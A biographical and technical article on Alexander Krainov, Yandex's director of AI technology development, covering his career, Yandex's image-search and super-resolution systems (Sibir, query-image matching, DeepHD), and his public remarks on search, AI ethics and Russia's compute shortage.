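# Alexander Krainov: career from Yandex computer vision to director of AI technology development

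## Education, early work and posts at Yandex

Alexander Krainov is a Russian technology manager at Yandex, the internet company that runs Russia's best-known search engine and the voice assistant Alice. He spent nine years leading the company's work on computer vision, which is software that extracts information from images and video, for example by recognising objects or finding similar pictures. He then headed its Machine Intelligence Laboratory, a unit for experimental AI products, and is now its director of AI technology development.

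Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A large language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text, usually by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word and adding it. In May 2023 Yandex built one such model, YandexGPT, into its assistant Alice, so that people could ask for a business letter or a gift idea. Yandex warned users that the assistant might get facts wrong.

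### Education

Most public information about Krainov's career comes from two short speaker biographies, both titled *Alexander Krainov*. One is from Yandex and accompanied his appearance at its YaTalks conference in 2022. The other is undated and comes from ICT Week, a technology event in Uzbekistan. Neither mentions a university or a degree.

Krainov's education remains unknown. The nearest thing to a clue is *Krainov, Aleksandr Georgievich*, an entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian database of mathematical papers and talks. It lists Yandex and ITMO University, a technical university in St Petersburg, under "Organisations", but doesn't specify whether he studied at ITMO, taught there or had some other tie to it. The database's entry for a different man, *Krainov Aleksandr Valer'evich*, an associate professor, lists Tomsk Polytechnic University under the same heading, presumably because it employs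 him. If the site uses the heading consistently, Krainov is more likely to have worked or taught at ITMO than to have taken a degree there, though the evidence is weak either way.

The two men are easy to confuse because they share a first name and surname and both appear in a database for mathematicians. The Tomsk Krainov is a candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, a Russian research degree roughly equal to a PhD. The entry for Yandex's Krainov lists no degree and only one item, a December 2023 seminar talk called "Machine Learning in Yandex". The patronymic, Georgievich or Valer'evich, is the safest way to tell them apart. The spelling of the surname doesn't distinguish them, because the Yandex manager's is also written as Kraynov in English.

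### Supermatrix, SPIRIT DSP and SeeStorm

According to ICT Week, Krainov began his career in a scientific team called Supermatrix, where he worked on the "machine design of the topology of superconducting matrices". The phrase reads like a literal translation from Russian. The matrices were presumably arrays of identical small circuit elements, arranged in rows and columns and made from superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance when cold enough. Russian chip engineers use "topology" to mean layout, the exact shape and position of every element and connecting line, and in machine design, software works out that layout.

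A layout program takes a list of elements and their connections, places each element, and then routes the lines between them, keeping a minimum distance between lines that must not touch. A person can do this on paper for a dozen elements, but in a large array moving one line can require moving its neighbours, and then theirs, so engineers used computers. ICT Week leaves out what the arrays were for, when Krainov worked on them and which part of the work was his.

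His next known employer was SPIRIT DSP, where he was product director. He held the same post at its subsidiary SeeStorm. DSP stands for digital signal processing, the treatment of sound or pictures as streams of numbers. According to ICT Week, his work at the two companies covered compression and transmission of audio and video, speech recognition, video conferencing, computer vision and 3D modelling.

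A video call uses most of these. Even at a modest 640 by 480 pixels and 25 frames a second, uncompressed video comes to about 23 megabytes a second. Compression software shrinks this by sending one complete picture and then mostly the differences between each frame and the ones before it. With sound, it can drop detail that listeners hardly notice. Some of the data arrives late or never, so the program at the other end has to fill the gaps. All of this must happen in a fraction of a second, or people start talking over each other. Speech recognition turns the sound of a voice into text. 3D modelling produces a digital shape, such as a head, that a computer can redraw from any angle.

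A product director decides what a company should build, for whom and in what order. ICT Week writes that Krainov "was engaged in" algorithms of these kinds, which could mean that he only set the direction or that he also wrote some of the code. It doesn't specify which subjects belonged to the parent company and which to SeeStorm, but it does show that he was already familiar with computer vision when he came to Yandex.

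The information about both early jobs comes from ICT Week, since the Yandex biography starts with computer vision. Speakers or their employers usually supply such texts, so they are a decent guide to where a person worked but a poor one to how much he personally achieved there.

### Nine years in computer vision

Krainov led the development of computer vision products and algorithms at Yandex for nine years. The two biographies state this in almost the same words, but neither gives the year he started. He had completed those nine years and was heading the laboratory by the time of the YaTalks 2022 conference. Yandex's *Pyotr Popov*, the page of another speaker there, dates Popov's talk to 3 December. Krainov was therefore leading computer vision by the end of 2013 at the latest, and earlier if he moved to the laboratory before 2022. If "nine years" is eight and a half rounded up, he could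 have started in 2014.

Both biographies also omit the year he joined Yandex. He may have joined to lead computer vision, or he may have held another job there first.

If these dates are right, Krainov was in charge when the field shifted to neural networks. Yandex added them to its image search in December 2014, after trying them on traffic forecasts and speech. Its image products also include Sibir, which searches with a picture instead of words, and DeepHD, which enlarges and sharpens photos and video.

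Krainov led this development as a manager, and other people at Yandex wrote algorithms for it. One of them was Kostya Lakhman. According to his biography from the same conference, he joined the computer vision department in 2014, and his work included technology for a shared semantic space for images and text. This is a numerical map that places a photograph of a dog close to the words "a dog", so a search engine can match them. By 2022 Lakhman was head of the Computer Vision and ML Applications Department (ML is machine learning, the broader family of methods that includes neural networks). Krainov had therefore handed on the field by then, though it is unknown whether he handed it directly to Lakhman.

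### The Machine Intelligence Laboratory

At the end of 2022, Yandex described Krainov as head of the Machine Intelligence Laboratory, responsible for experimental AI-based products and technologies. Neither biography includes the laboratory's size, the date he took it over, or the name of any product it developed.

The unit kept its name for some time afterwards. Harbour.Space's profile of one lecturer, *radoslav neychev*, lists him as a senior research engineer in Yandex's Machine Intelligence Lab from January 2023 to June 2024, and as a head of machine learning development at "Yandex AI Lab" since then. Yandex may have renamed the laboratory in June 2024, or Neychev may have moved to another one.

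Yandex has also had a Machine Intelligence and Research division, whose name is similar to that of the laboratory where Krainov worked. Yandex created the division, headed by Misha Bilenko, as a central unit to unify the company's core machine learning technologies and bring research into its products. These technologies included MatrixNet, a machine learning platform from 2009 that nearly every Yandex service used. The division's mandate was far broader than the one described in Krainov's biographies, which place him only at the laboratory, so he should not be credited with the division's work.

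### The director's post

Krainov became director between the conference of December 2022 and 28 May 2024, when The Moscow Times (2024) called him Yandex's head of AI development. He still held the post on 29 September 2026, when the Russian business news site BFM.ru identified him by that title in *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026), a report comparing Russian AI with that of China and the United States.

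BFM.ru gives Krainov's title in Russian as *direktor po razvitiyu II*. *Razvitie* means development in the sense of growth or advancement, while software development is *razrabotka*. A director of *razvitie* oversees the direction of a field and need not run the teams that build the company's models. The English version of the title, "Head of AI development", can wrongly suggest that he runs those teams.

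Much of Krainov's job probably stayed the same when his title changed, though he may have gained duties that ICT Week's five-sentence biography leaves out. ICT Week, which uses the full title "Director for Development of AI Technologies", describes him as responsible for the direction of experimental AI-based products and technologies. Yandex had described his job at the laboratory in almost the same way. ICT Week also goes straight from his nine years in computer vision to the directorship, without mentioning the laboratory. Neychev's dates show that the laboratory still existed when Krainov was already director, so Yandex did not create the new title because it had closed the laboratory. It is unclear whether he continued to run it.

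As part of the post, Krainov also speaks for Yandex on AI at conferences and in the press. Neither biography lists YandexGPT, the Alice products or the company's basic research among his responsibilities, and Yandex has named other people to run its models and its main AI products.

### Who runs AI at Yandex

The speakers' pages for YaTalks 2022 show roughly how the company divided the work at the time. Krainov was responsible for experimental products and Lakhman for computer vision. Popov was chief executive of Yandex Technologies, whose responsibilities covered machine learning, from scientific research to its use in services, and keeping all of Yandex online 99.99% of the time. A separate team of scientists works on fundamental problems. Yandex Research's *About us* describes the team as working on vision, language, speech and recommendation systems and publishing at the leading machine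 learning conferences.

Yandex's language models had separate leadership. In September 2023 the company made Alexey Gusakov chief technology officer of Search. He had been head of Machine Intelligence and Research in the Search division, and the company credited his leadership with both YandexGPT and the network behind its image-generating app, Shedevrum. That network is a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing random noise step by step. Gusakov had joined in 2015, played a pivotal part in Search's first neural network and led the development of Alice. As chief technology officer, he was to advance large language models further and put neural networks into Yandex's services, tasks that an outsider would expect of a "head of AI development".

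He was then promoted again, according to *A.Gusakov became the technical director of the Yandex Search and advertising Technologies* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency AK&M. He took over technology for a business group that includes Alice and smart devices, the browser, maps and the team that develops generative models. He also became responsible for creating technologies for all of Yandex. The appointment may have been made a year earlier than the report's date of 11 March 2026 suggests, because the report gives Yandex's annual results for 2024, including revenue of 1.09 trillion roubles, and a report from March 2026 would normally have included the 2025 figures.

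Several independent units at Yandex had been developing Alice AI, the company's assistant and family of models, for different services. On 3 July 2026 Yandex merged them into one team under Dmitry Timko, who had overseen a transformation of Search, as described in CNews' *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026). The aim was to turn ideas into releases faster. Timko's team also took over the assistants for particular professions, including one for lawyers and one for accountants, which had grown from experiments into products with paying subscribers. Alexander Popovsky took over Search in Russia and abroad.

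In September, Ekaterina Serazhim became technical director of Alice AI, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» назначил новых технических директоров «Алисы AI», «Поиска» и «Умных устройств»* (2026). She had been technical director of Search, where she led the introduction of AI answers. Her main task is a single reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. She is also responsible for the software around the model that turns it into an agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as reply. Two weeks later Yandex presented an experimental model called Alice AI Foundation LLM. It has 80 billion active parameters, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026). The model has a mixture-of-experts design, so only some of its many specialised parts are active for each piece of text, which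 saves computation.

Two teams are building Serazhim's reasoning model, her own and one that CNews calls only "R&D". Krainov is responsible for experimental technology, which could plausibly include some of the R&D team's work, but no published description of his post connects him with it.

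## Image search and computer vision at Yandex

Yandex introduced three major image technologies during or close to the years when Krainov led computer vision: Sibir, DeepHD and a neural network that matches typed queries to pictures.

### Sibir

Search engines used to find pictures by the words around them. A query for "ants" could bring up a photo of caterpillars from an article about both insects. Yandex gave this example when it opened Sibir, its reverse image search technology, to users of Yandex.com. The name is Russian for Siberia and plays on CBIR, short for content-based image retrieval, which means searching for pictures by what they show. The Canadian service TinEye had already brought reverse image search to the web in 2008.

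Sibir turns the query picture into a set of "visual phrases", Yandex's term for numerical descriptions of key features in an image. It then selects the pictures on the internet that contain the same visual phrases, compares the positions of the features, and puts the closest matches at the top.

Yandex did not explain how it computed the phrases. Engineers at the time commonly picked out small distinctive patches of an image, such as the corner of a window, described the pattern of light and dark in each as a list of numbers, and gave similar lists the same code. A search engine can then keep an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the pictures for each code.

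The index below is an invented example. The query is a photo of a bicycle with the visual phrases 12 (front wheel), 31 (saddle), 47 (maker's badge) and 58 (pedal).

| Picture in the index | Its visual phrases | Shared with the query |
|---|---|---|
| A. The same photo with the pedal cropped out | 12, 31, 47 | 3 |
| B. Another photo of the same bicycle | 12, 31, 80 | 2 |
| C. A beach | 5, 66, 90 | 0 |
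| D. A poster of scattered bicycle parts | 12, 47, 58 | 3 |
| E. A cat | 7, 22, 71 | 0 |

The computer looks up the query's four phrases. Phrase 12 leads to A, B and D, phrase 31 to A and B, phrase 47 to A and D, and phrase 58 to D alone, so the computer never has to examine the beach or the cat. A and D share three phrases each with the query, so the computer compares positions to separate them. The wheel, saddle and badge have the same arrangement in A as in the query, but they are scattered in D, the poster. The poster therefore drops to last place, behind B, where the wheel and saddle are in the right places.

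Narrowing matters because the last step, comparing positions, is slow. If it took a millionth of a second per picture, one processor would need almost three hours to get through ten billion pictures. Yandex wanted to search tens of billions and reported that the whole process, including the upload, took less than a second.

The company compared the need for such a search to a toothache, which people don't think about until they have one. Someone might want to check whether a seller's photo really shows the flat on offer, identify a strange animal, find a larger copy of a picture, catch a website using their photograph without permission, or buy a watch seen on a blog. Sibir could find the same picture, pictures with identical fragments and some others containing the same object. It could not yet tell users what they had photographed, but Yandex described this ability as a goal for the near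 future.

Search Engine Watch's *Yandex's Sibir Reverse Image Search Technology is Pure Awesome* mostly retells Yandex's announcement, so it is weak evidence of how well Sibir worked. It also exaggerates one claim. Yandex wrote that very few companies had products able to search tens of billions of images, but the article contrasts Sibir with other companies that could handle only small collections.

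Sibir launched in Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus a year before it launched on Yandex.com, and in Turkey a week before, but both accounts are undated. Yandex's description doesn't mention neural networks, which the company added to image search in December 2014, so the Yandex.com launch was probably earlier than that and the Russian launch in 2013 or before. Krainov may have been in charge by then, or he may have taken over an existing system.

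Yandex credits Sibir to "developers at Yandex" without naming them. Kostya Lakhman worked on reverse image search, according to Yandex's biography of him, but he joined in 2014, so he probably improved the system after its Russian launch rather than building the original.

### Matching words to pictures

Sibir helped people who already had a picture. For typed queries, the search engine still relied only on the text around each image on the web page until 2015, when Yandex introduced a neural network that compared the query with the image itself.

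Alexander Chigorin's 2016 slides, *Matching image and query in Yandex.Images search*, explain how such a network worked. Its training data came from image search results. The top five results for each of 1.1 million queries were paired with the query as correct matches, up to 5.5 million in all, and random images served as wrong answers. This saved people from labelling millions of pictures by hand, but mistakes in the results became part of the training data. If caterpillars ranked in the top five for "ants", for example, the network was trained to treat them as correct matches.

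The system combined two existing tools. GoogleNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, turned each picture into a list of numbers. Word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts, did the same for the words in the query. Yandex trained word2vec on search queries.

An early design fed a query and a picture into further network layers, which decided whether the two matched. Running those layers for every candidate picture would slow down each search. The final design represented words and pictures as points in a shared semantic space. A search engine can calculate the pictures' positions in advance, so when a query arrives it only has to calculate the query's position and measure distances. Chigorin cited two earlier systems from outside Yandex for this idea, DeViSE and DSSM.

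Training used groups of three: a query Q, a suitable picture P and an unsuitable picture N. The network tried to minimise

max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + m, 0)

where d is the distance between two points on the map and m is a margin, the minimum lead that the suitable picture should have. Suppose that m is 0.2, the query is "racehorse", and a photo of a racehorse lies at a distance of 0.5. If the unsuitable picture is a hotel at 0.9, the sum is −0.2, so the penalty is zero and the network learns nothing. If it is a deer at 0.6, the penalty is 0.1, and training moves the deer away or the racehorse closer. (The distances are invented, but the racehorse, hotel and deer are Chigorin's.)

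Random wrong answers are mostly hotels. To find more deer, Chigorin took several random pictures from the batch the network was already processing and trained on the one it found hardest to tell from the right answer. The network had already computed those pictures' positions, so choosing among them took little extra computation. The table shows the trained networks' error rates when they chose between the right answer and either one or 40 wrong ones.

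| Training method | Picking the picture for a query: 1 wrong / 40 wrong | Picking the query for a picture: 1 wrong / 40 wrong | Gain in Yandex's relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random wrong picture | 4.01% / 38.81% | 5.69% / 47.55% | about 2,000 |
| Hardest of 20 wrong pictures | 3.72% / 31.10% | 9.16% / 50.69% | about 1,900 |
| Hardest of 20, trained in both directions | 3.89% / 32.22% | 4.39% / 34.55% | about 2,500 |
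| The same, with the word numbers also adjustable | 3.17% / 27.12% | 3.21% / 28.21% | about 4,000 |

Training on harder examples made the network better at choosing a picture for a query, but the relevance score fell slightly, which Chigorin called "strange". The score fell because the network had become much worse at the reverse task, choosing the query for a given picture. When it had to choose between the correct query and a single wrong one, its error rate rose from 5.69% to 9.16%. Training in both directions fixed this.

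The largest gain came from letting the network adjust the numbers for the words as well. Some of the biggest changes were to the numbers for the Russian words for "with", "in" and "photo". These words give almost no information about what a picture shows, so the network had presumably given them too much weight before.

The relevance score was internal to Yandex and its unit is unknown. It can rank the four methods, but it can't show how much better the results looked to users or how Yandex compared with its rivals.

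Chigorin also ran the system in reverse, to produce queries for a picture. It produced "fishing in Altai" for one image but failed on others. Its suggestions for one picture mixed the name of the actor Smoktunovsky with "old man", and for another they ranged from speed skating to Paralympic biathlon. He reported that the same method worked for matching queries with videos and web pages, and users with advertisements.

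Only his slides explain the method in detail, but they don't show which parts he did himself. Lakhman also worked on a shared space of this kind, so at least two engineers worked on the problem. Krainov led this field at Yandex in 2015 under any interpretation of his dates, but neither the slides nor Yandex's history of its search networks mentions him.

### DeepHD

DeepHD is Yandex's neural-network technology for super-resolution, which produces a larger, sharper image from a small one by estimating the missing detail. It dates from 2018, according to Mikhail Parakhin (2018), then Yandex's chief technology officer, in *A Look Back at Yandex Tech in 2018*.

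A 640 by 360 frame has 230,400 pixels. Doubling its width and height gives 1,280 by 720, or 921,600 pixels. Even if the software kept every original pixel unchanged, it would have to estimate the other 691,200, three quarters of the new frame. It usually has to estimate more, because compression has damaged the original pixels too.

DeepHD processes each frame in two steps, with a separate neural network for each. One network removes compression artefacts, the blocks and smudges that appear when software shrinks a video file. The other enlarges the cleaned frame. The team had hoped to do everything with one network, as described in Toloka's *DeepHD Technology*, but that network kept adding detail to the artefacts and making them sharper. (Toloka is a platform that pays people to do small tasks for AI developers.)

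Training required the same video in good and bad quality, but old films rarely exist in both, so the team made its own pairs. It collected several dozen Ultra HD videos and reduced them to 1080p to serve as the target output. It then halved the resolution again and compressed the results by varying amounts to imitate poor video. A network trained this way learns to reverse the kinds of damage in its training videos, and may do less well on scratches or faded film.

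The cleaning network was trained to keep the average difference between its output and the original frame small, which removes artefacts but causes blur. Suppose a pixel on the edge of an object is equally likely to be black (0) or white (255). If the training measure squares each error, as is usual, predicting either colour gives an average squared error of about 32,500, while predicting mid-grey (127.5) gives about 16,300. The network therefore outputs grey, which softens sharp edges.

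The enlarging network avoids this by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an enlarged frame, and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from a real one. The discriminator can easily detect a grey smear, so the generator has to produce crisp edges and believable texture. The team trained the generator alone at first, because an untrained generator would produce noise, which the discriminator would identify too easily for the generator to learn anything. The team also penalised the generator when VGG19, an existing image-recognition network, produced different descriptions of the generated frame and the original. This discouraged the generator from producing a convincing picture of something else.

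The resulting model worked on old films but was too slow for live television. The team ran it on many poor-quality videos and trained a smaller network to copy its output, a method called knowledge distillation. The smaller network was ten times faster and only slightly worse. One Nvidia Tesla V100, a data-centre chip, could process a television channel with 576 lines per frame.

To judge quality, the team paid people on Toloka to choose the better image in each pair. They chose the final models' images more than 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if two versions were equally good. They also preferred video that DeepHD had enlarged from 576 to 720 lines over original 720-line video in 60% of comparisons. These are good results for appearance, but they don't measure accuracy, because people looked at each pair for a few seconds and chose the image they liked, and a face with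 invented eyelashes can easily look better than a blurred one.

Yandex claimed that DeepHD "does not alter the image by adding things that aren't already there". It presumably meant whole objects, since it called the frames "semantically identical" before and after. Toloka's account, which describes GANs filling in missing hair and eyelashes, is more accurate about fine detail. Such invented detail is harmless in an old comedy, but it makes an enlarged picture unreliable as evidence for identifying a stranger or reading a number plate.

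Yandex applied DeepHD to its whole image database so that people looking for a photo could get a larger version. It also used the technology on Soviet films and cartoons at KinoPoisk, its film service, and marked them with a "dHD" logo. According to Yandex (2019), DeepHD had improved streams in real time on the television service Yandex.Live since 2018. Parakhin called DeepHD the first video super-resolution technology to use GANs for better quality in real time, but the company offered no comparison with competing products to support its claim.

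Similar tools have since become common. YouTube automatically enlarges old videos to 1080p for television viewers, who can turn the feature off, according to hi-tech.ua's *YouTube will automatically upscale old videos to Full HD*. Yandex used a different network, YandexART, to restore newsreels for a television series about the 1980 Olympics, according to www1.ru's *YandexART Neural Network Helped Restore Footage of the 1980 Olympics* (2024).

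Yandex and Parakhin credit DeepHD to the computer vision team, while Toloka credits it to the Computer Vision and ML Applications department. None of them names an engineer or a manager. Lakhman headed that department by 2022, but his biography doesn't mention DeepHD, and he may not have been in charge when the team built it.

### Who deserves the credit

Krainov deserves credit for leading the area of work in which Yandex developed the matching network and DeepHD, and possibly Sibir, but there is no evidence that he invented any of them. His biographies from Yandex and ICT Week mention "computer vision products and algorithms" without naming any.

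A head of computer vision would normally choose projects, hire people and decide when a product was ready. These decisions can matter as much as a clever algorithm, but it is unknown which of them Krainov made. Signed papers, patents or colleagues' accounts could show this. No source connects his earlier work on video compression to DeepHD, although DeepHD's first step repairs the damage that compression causes.

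Yandex sometimes links a manager to a particular advance. In its September 2026 report on new appointments, CNews wrote that image search began using transformers, a newer kind of neural network, under Ekaterina Serazhim's leadership. Krainov's biographies contain no comparable statement about any system.

In its 2018 DeepHD announcement, Yandex placed the computer vision team inside the Machine Intelligence and Research division, which it had created under Misha Bilenko. Bilenko therefore has some claim to credit, alongside Krainov, for Yandex's work in computer vision.

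The detailed accounts of Yandex's vision work come from people other than Krainov, though he may also have explained it in public. Math-Net.Ru lists one talk by him, "Machine Learning in Yandex", but the title is too broad to show whether he discussed image search. The database covers mainly academic events, so he could easily have spoken about Sibir or DeepHD at an industry conference it doesn't include.

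### Image search in 2026

Yandex's image search still accepts a picture as a query. It returns exact copies and similar images, such as other kittens of the same breed, according to *Image search*, a help page for Yandex's browser. Since 2024, people have also been able to combine a picture with a typed question in Neuro, a search feature that summarises what it finds.

Other companies can build the search into their own software. Yandex Cloud's *Searching for images by image*, a guide updated in December 2025, explains how a program can submit a picture and receive matches from the Yandex Images index. Each query picture gets a "CBIR ID", which lets the program fetch more pages of results without submitting the picture again. The ID keeps the old acronym, but the guide doesn't indicate whether the search still uses any of Sibir's original method.

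In August 2026 Yandex's image search began to analyse a picture together with the text on its page, having previously analysed them separately. CNews reported that if a page shows one model of phone but mentions another, the search is now more likely to recognise the phone in the photo. Yandex trained a large model and then developed several compact ones from it for different stages of the search, according to iXBT.com's *«Яндекс» научил поиск по картинкам одновременно понимать фото и текст* (2026). Yandex does the heaviest calculations in advance, so results take no longer to appear than before. The company reported a noticeable rise in the share of relevant pictures near the top of the results.

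## Public roles and statements as director

### Councils and committees

In 2022 Krainov sat on the expert council of the Ilya Segalovich Award, according to Yandex's biography of him. The award is Yandex's prize for computer science researchers and is named after the company's co-founder.

His larger role is in AI ethics. The website of AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* lists Krainov as a member of the commission for the code, head of its working group on best practices and a member of its group on education. The alliance is an association of companies founded in 2019 to spread the use of AI. Its code has 1,294 signatories. Signing is voluntary, and the code is not binding and covers only civil uses of AI.

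The best-practices group has 18 members, from companies such as Rosatom and MTS and from several universities. It decides whether a practice should go into the code, so Krainov has some influence over what Russian companies promise to do but no power to make them keep those promises.

Krainov holds the seat in his own name, though presumably because he works for Yandex. Yandex is separately a member of the alliance, as AI Alliance Russia mentioned in July 2026. The commission also includes lawyers, doctors and a philosopher. Membership of it does not confer a seat on the alliance's supervisory board, which is chaired by Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. There is no evidence that Krainov belongs to that board.

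Krainov was also scientific editor of AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), which discusses 42 questions, such as whether judges may use AI and whether a chatbot should apologise if it offends someone. A scientific editor in Russian publishing usually checks a text for accuracy, so Krainov shares responsibility for the book, but he may not agree with every answer in it. The other three editors worked at Sberbank, including the editor-in-chief, Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the ethics commission.

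### Conferences and teaching

Krainov seems to have become a director earlier than Yandex's biography suggests. AI Alliance Russia's *Alliance experts participate in discussion on ethics in AI at OpenTalks.AI* (22 February 2022) already gives him the title. Yandex introduced him as head of the Machine Intelligence Laboratory ten months later, so he probably held both posts at once rather than becoming director afterwards. If he had already left computer vision by February 2022, his nine years there began around early 2013.

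Two of his later appearances were in Innopolis, a technology town in Tatarstan. On 19 December 2023 he gave a talk called "Machine Learning in Yandex" at Innopolis University's main scientific seminar, according to Math-Net.Ru. On 26 September 2024 he returned for an AI session at the digital forum of BRICS, a group of countries including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

A photograph of that session by Maksim Bogodvid (2024) shows Krainov with Neznamov, two other specialists and an official from the State Council, which advises Russia's president. Both specialists, Anastasia Ugleva and Andrei Ignatyev, belong to the ethics commission's education group, so Krainov was mostly among colleagues. Another Bogodvid photograph from the forum shows him with the rector of Innopolis University and managers from Gazprom Neft and MTS. The captions don't include anyone's remarks.

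On 27 November 2024, Krainov attended the Young Scientists Congress in Sirius, on the Black Sea coast. According to a caption by Ekaterina Chesnokova (2024), he was at a session on technology in humanities research and the preservation of Russia's cultural heritage.

He also accepted the "AI Russia in the World" prize on behalf of Yandex at the AI Awards in Moscow on 29 April 2026. A separate prize for personal contribution to AI went to the scientist Ivan Oseledets, according to MGIMO AI Centre (2026).

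In a report on a ChatGPT meetup, ITMO.NEWS described Krainov as head of an online master's programme that ITMO University and Yandex run together. This role probably explains why Math-Net.Ru lists ITMO under his name.

### Why he favoured Google over Anthropic

On 3 June 2026, at the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum, Krainov predicted that companies with advanced search engines would lead the development of new AI systems in the coming years. He thought Google was likelier to win than Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, or others that develop only neural networks. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported three premises:

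1. When people ask an AI model questions, it often has to search for information that its training data lacked.
2. Search engines are much more difficult to create than large language models.
3. The world has only five global search engines.

Models depend on search for recent facts. If a model finished training in May, its training data can't include the score of a match in June. To answer a question about the match, the model usually writes a search query, reads the pages that come back and composes an answer from them. The ethics commission describes the same division of labour in its published answers, with search engines finding the documents and generative AI writing the answer.

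It is less clear that search engines are harder to build than language models. A global search engine has to copy billions of pages, keep the copies fresh, filter out spam and answer in a fraction of a second. It also learns from earlier users' clicks, which a newcomer has no record of. Many companies have built a language model within a few years, but they are competing to build the best one, which takes a huge number of scarce chips. Krainov argued in September that Russia would fall behind for lack of them. If good language models were easy to build, Yandex's search engine would protect it from that problem better than he seems to think it does.

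He didn't name the five search engines in TASS's account. Google, Microsoft's Bing, China's Baidu and Yandex are presumably four of them.

Even if all three premises are true, Google's advantage doesn't follow, because an AI company can pay to use someone else's search engine. OpenAI relied on outside search providers when it added web search to ChatGPT in 2024, and Yandex sells access to its own image index through Yandex Cloud. The supplier can raise the price or stop selling, and that risk grows with AI agents, which may run hundreds of searches for a single task. Owning a search engine therefore makes searches cheaper and access to them more reliable. It helps much less with tasks such as writing code, where the model can often work from the files it is given.

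So far the race has not gone as Krainov's argument would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both started without a search engine, and in late 2026 their models were among the strongest in the world, alongside Google's. Krainov was talking about the coming years, so he may still be right about the winner. But Google also designs its own AI chips and has large profits to spend, so a Google victory would not show that search was the reason.

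Krainov also had a stake in the argument. If search decides who wins, Yandex has an advantage over Sberbank, its main Russian rival in AI, which has no comparable search engine. He had already said at ITMO in 2023 that Yandex specialised in search and used neural networks to make the results shorter and more personal.

He added at the forum that language models would never replace search. He described them as an add-on, like the web page that displays the results, and said AI is competing with that page while a search engine keeps working "under the 'hood'". This is plausible, but it is worse for Yandex than it sounds, because search companies earn much of their money from advertisements on the results page. If people read their answers in another company's app, a search engine could still supply the results but lose most of that income.

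### Compute and the Russian lag

Krainov was more pessimistic at the BIS summit, an annual information security conference, in September 2026. He argued that unequal access to compute would make Russia fall behind in AI. Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models. According to BFM.ru, the participants agreed that Russia already trailed the United States and China and that the shortage of compute would keep widening the gap. BFM.ru also reported that Krainov agreed with German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, who stressed how hard it was to develop Russian AI in current conditions.

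A few days earlier, Gref told Sberbank's GigaConf conference that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, according to Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). He blamed a shortage of compute, and his explanation also shows why Krainov's "unequal access" matters. Developers improve a model by trying many designs, settings and training methods, and Chinese companies can try more of them at the same time.

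As an invented example, suppose two laboratories each want to test 60 designs and every test takes a month. A laboratory that can run ten tests at once finishes in six months, while one that can run only two needs two and a half years. The slower laboratory can partly catch up by copying the many models that Chinese companies publish, which may be one reason the lag isn't longer. But copying could become harder. According to AI Alliance Russia, Vedyakhin expected in July 2026 that Russia would keep some access to Chinese AI, but that it might become more regulated.

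Russian executives had given similar figures for at least a year. The table also includes estimates from bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), the Indian news site ThePrint, and *Herman Gref*, a summary of Gref's interviews.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Lag | Behind whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Russian industry leaders | about 6 months | global competitors |
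| November 2025 | Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank | 6 to 9 months | the United States and China |
| June 2026 | German Gref, Sberbank | 6 to 8 months | China |
| September 2026 | German Gref, Sberbank | about 6 months | China |

These figures are rough. Sberbank develops its own model, GigaChat, so it has a reason to describe the gap as small. Gref also put China about half a year behind the United States, which would leave Russia a year behind the Americans, more than Vedyakhin's estimate. Computerra mentions no test or comparison of particular models to support Gref's number.

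The table shows a fairly steady lag, whereas the BIS participants expected a growing one. Both can be true, because if models improve twice as much in six months as they used to, a country that stays six months behind is twice as far behind in what its models can do.

There is good evidence that Russia is short of compute. The United States and its allies have kept Nvidia's main AI chips from Russia since 2022, and unofficial imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, which cites the newspaper Novaya Gazeta. Electricity companies are refusing to connect new data centres because they lack capacity. Russia's Baikal AI chips are not due until around 2029 or 2030. Gref hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Sberbank has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba,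 according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026).

Valery Stromov told BFM.ru in September 2026 that investment in Yandex's Alice AI was 20 to 30 times smaller than at Western competitors, which he said encouraged creative solutions. In October, Yandex was moving its largest supercomputers to new sites after drone attacks, according to CNews, though the company said the machines were undamaged.

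Besides the shortage of compute, Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames the war in Ukraine and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists. Its example of a successful business is Nebius, a Dutch company founded by Arkady Volozh, who also founded Yandex. Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI compute, which Krainov says Russia lacks. Gref, by contrast, considers Russian AI equal to China's in everything except compute. A Russian executive can probably discuss a shortage of chips in public more easily than the war or the people who left because of it.

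### Search ranking, regulation and AI risk

Krainov made his clearest statement about rules for AI at the OpenTalks.AI conference on 18 February 2022, when discussing search results. He argued that people trust a high-ranking result completely, which puts a heavy responsibility on the search engine. But he called deciding what is good and bad "an incredibly dangerous way to go". His principle was to interfere only in matters of life and death, and then to tell users and explain why.

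For example, if a page selling a fake cancer cure became popular, an ordinary search ranking could put it first, and a patient who followed its advice could die. Under Krainov's rule, Yandex might rank that page lower, as long as it said so, but would leave a page with bad advice about houseplants where it was.

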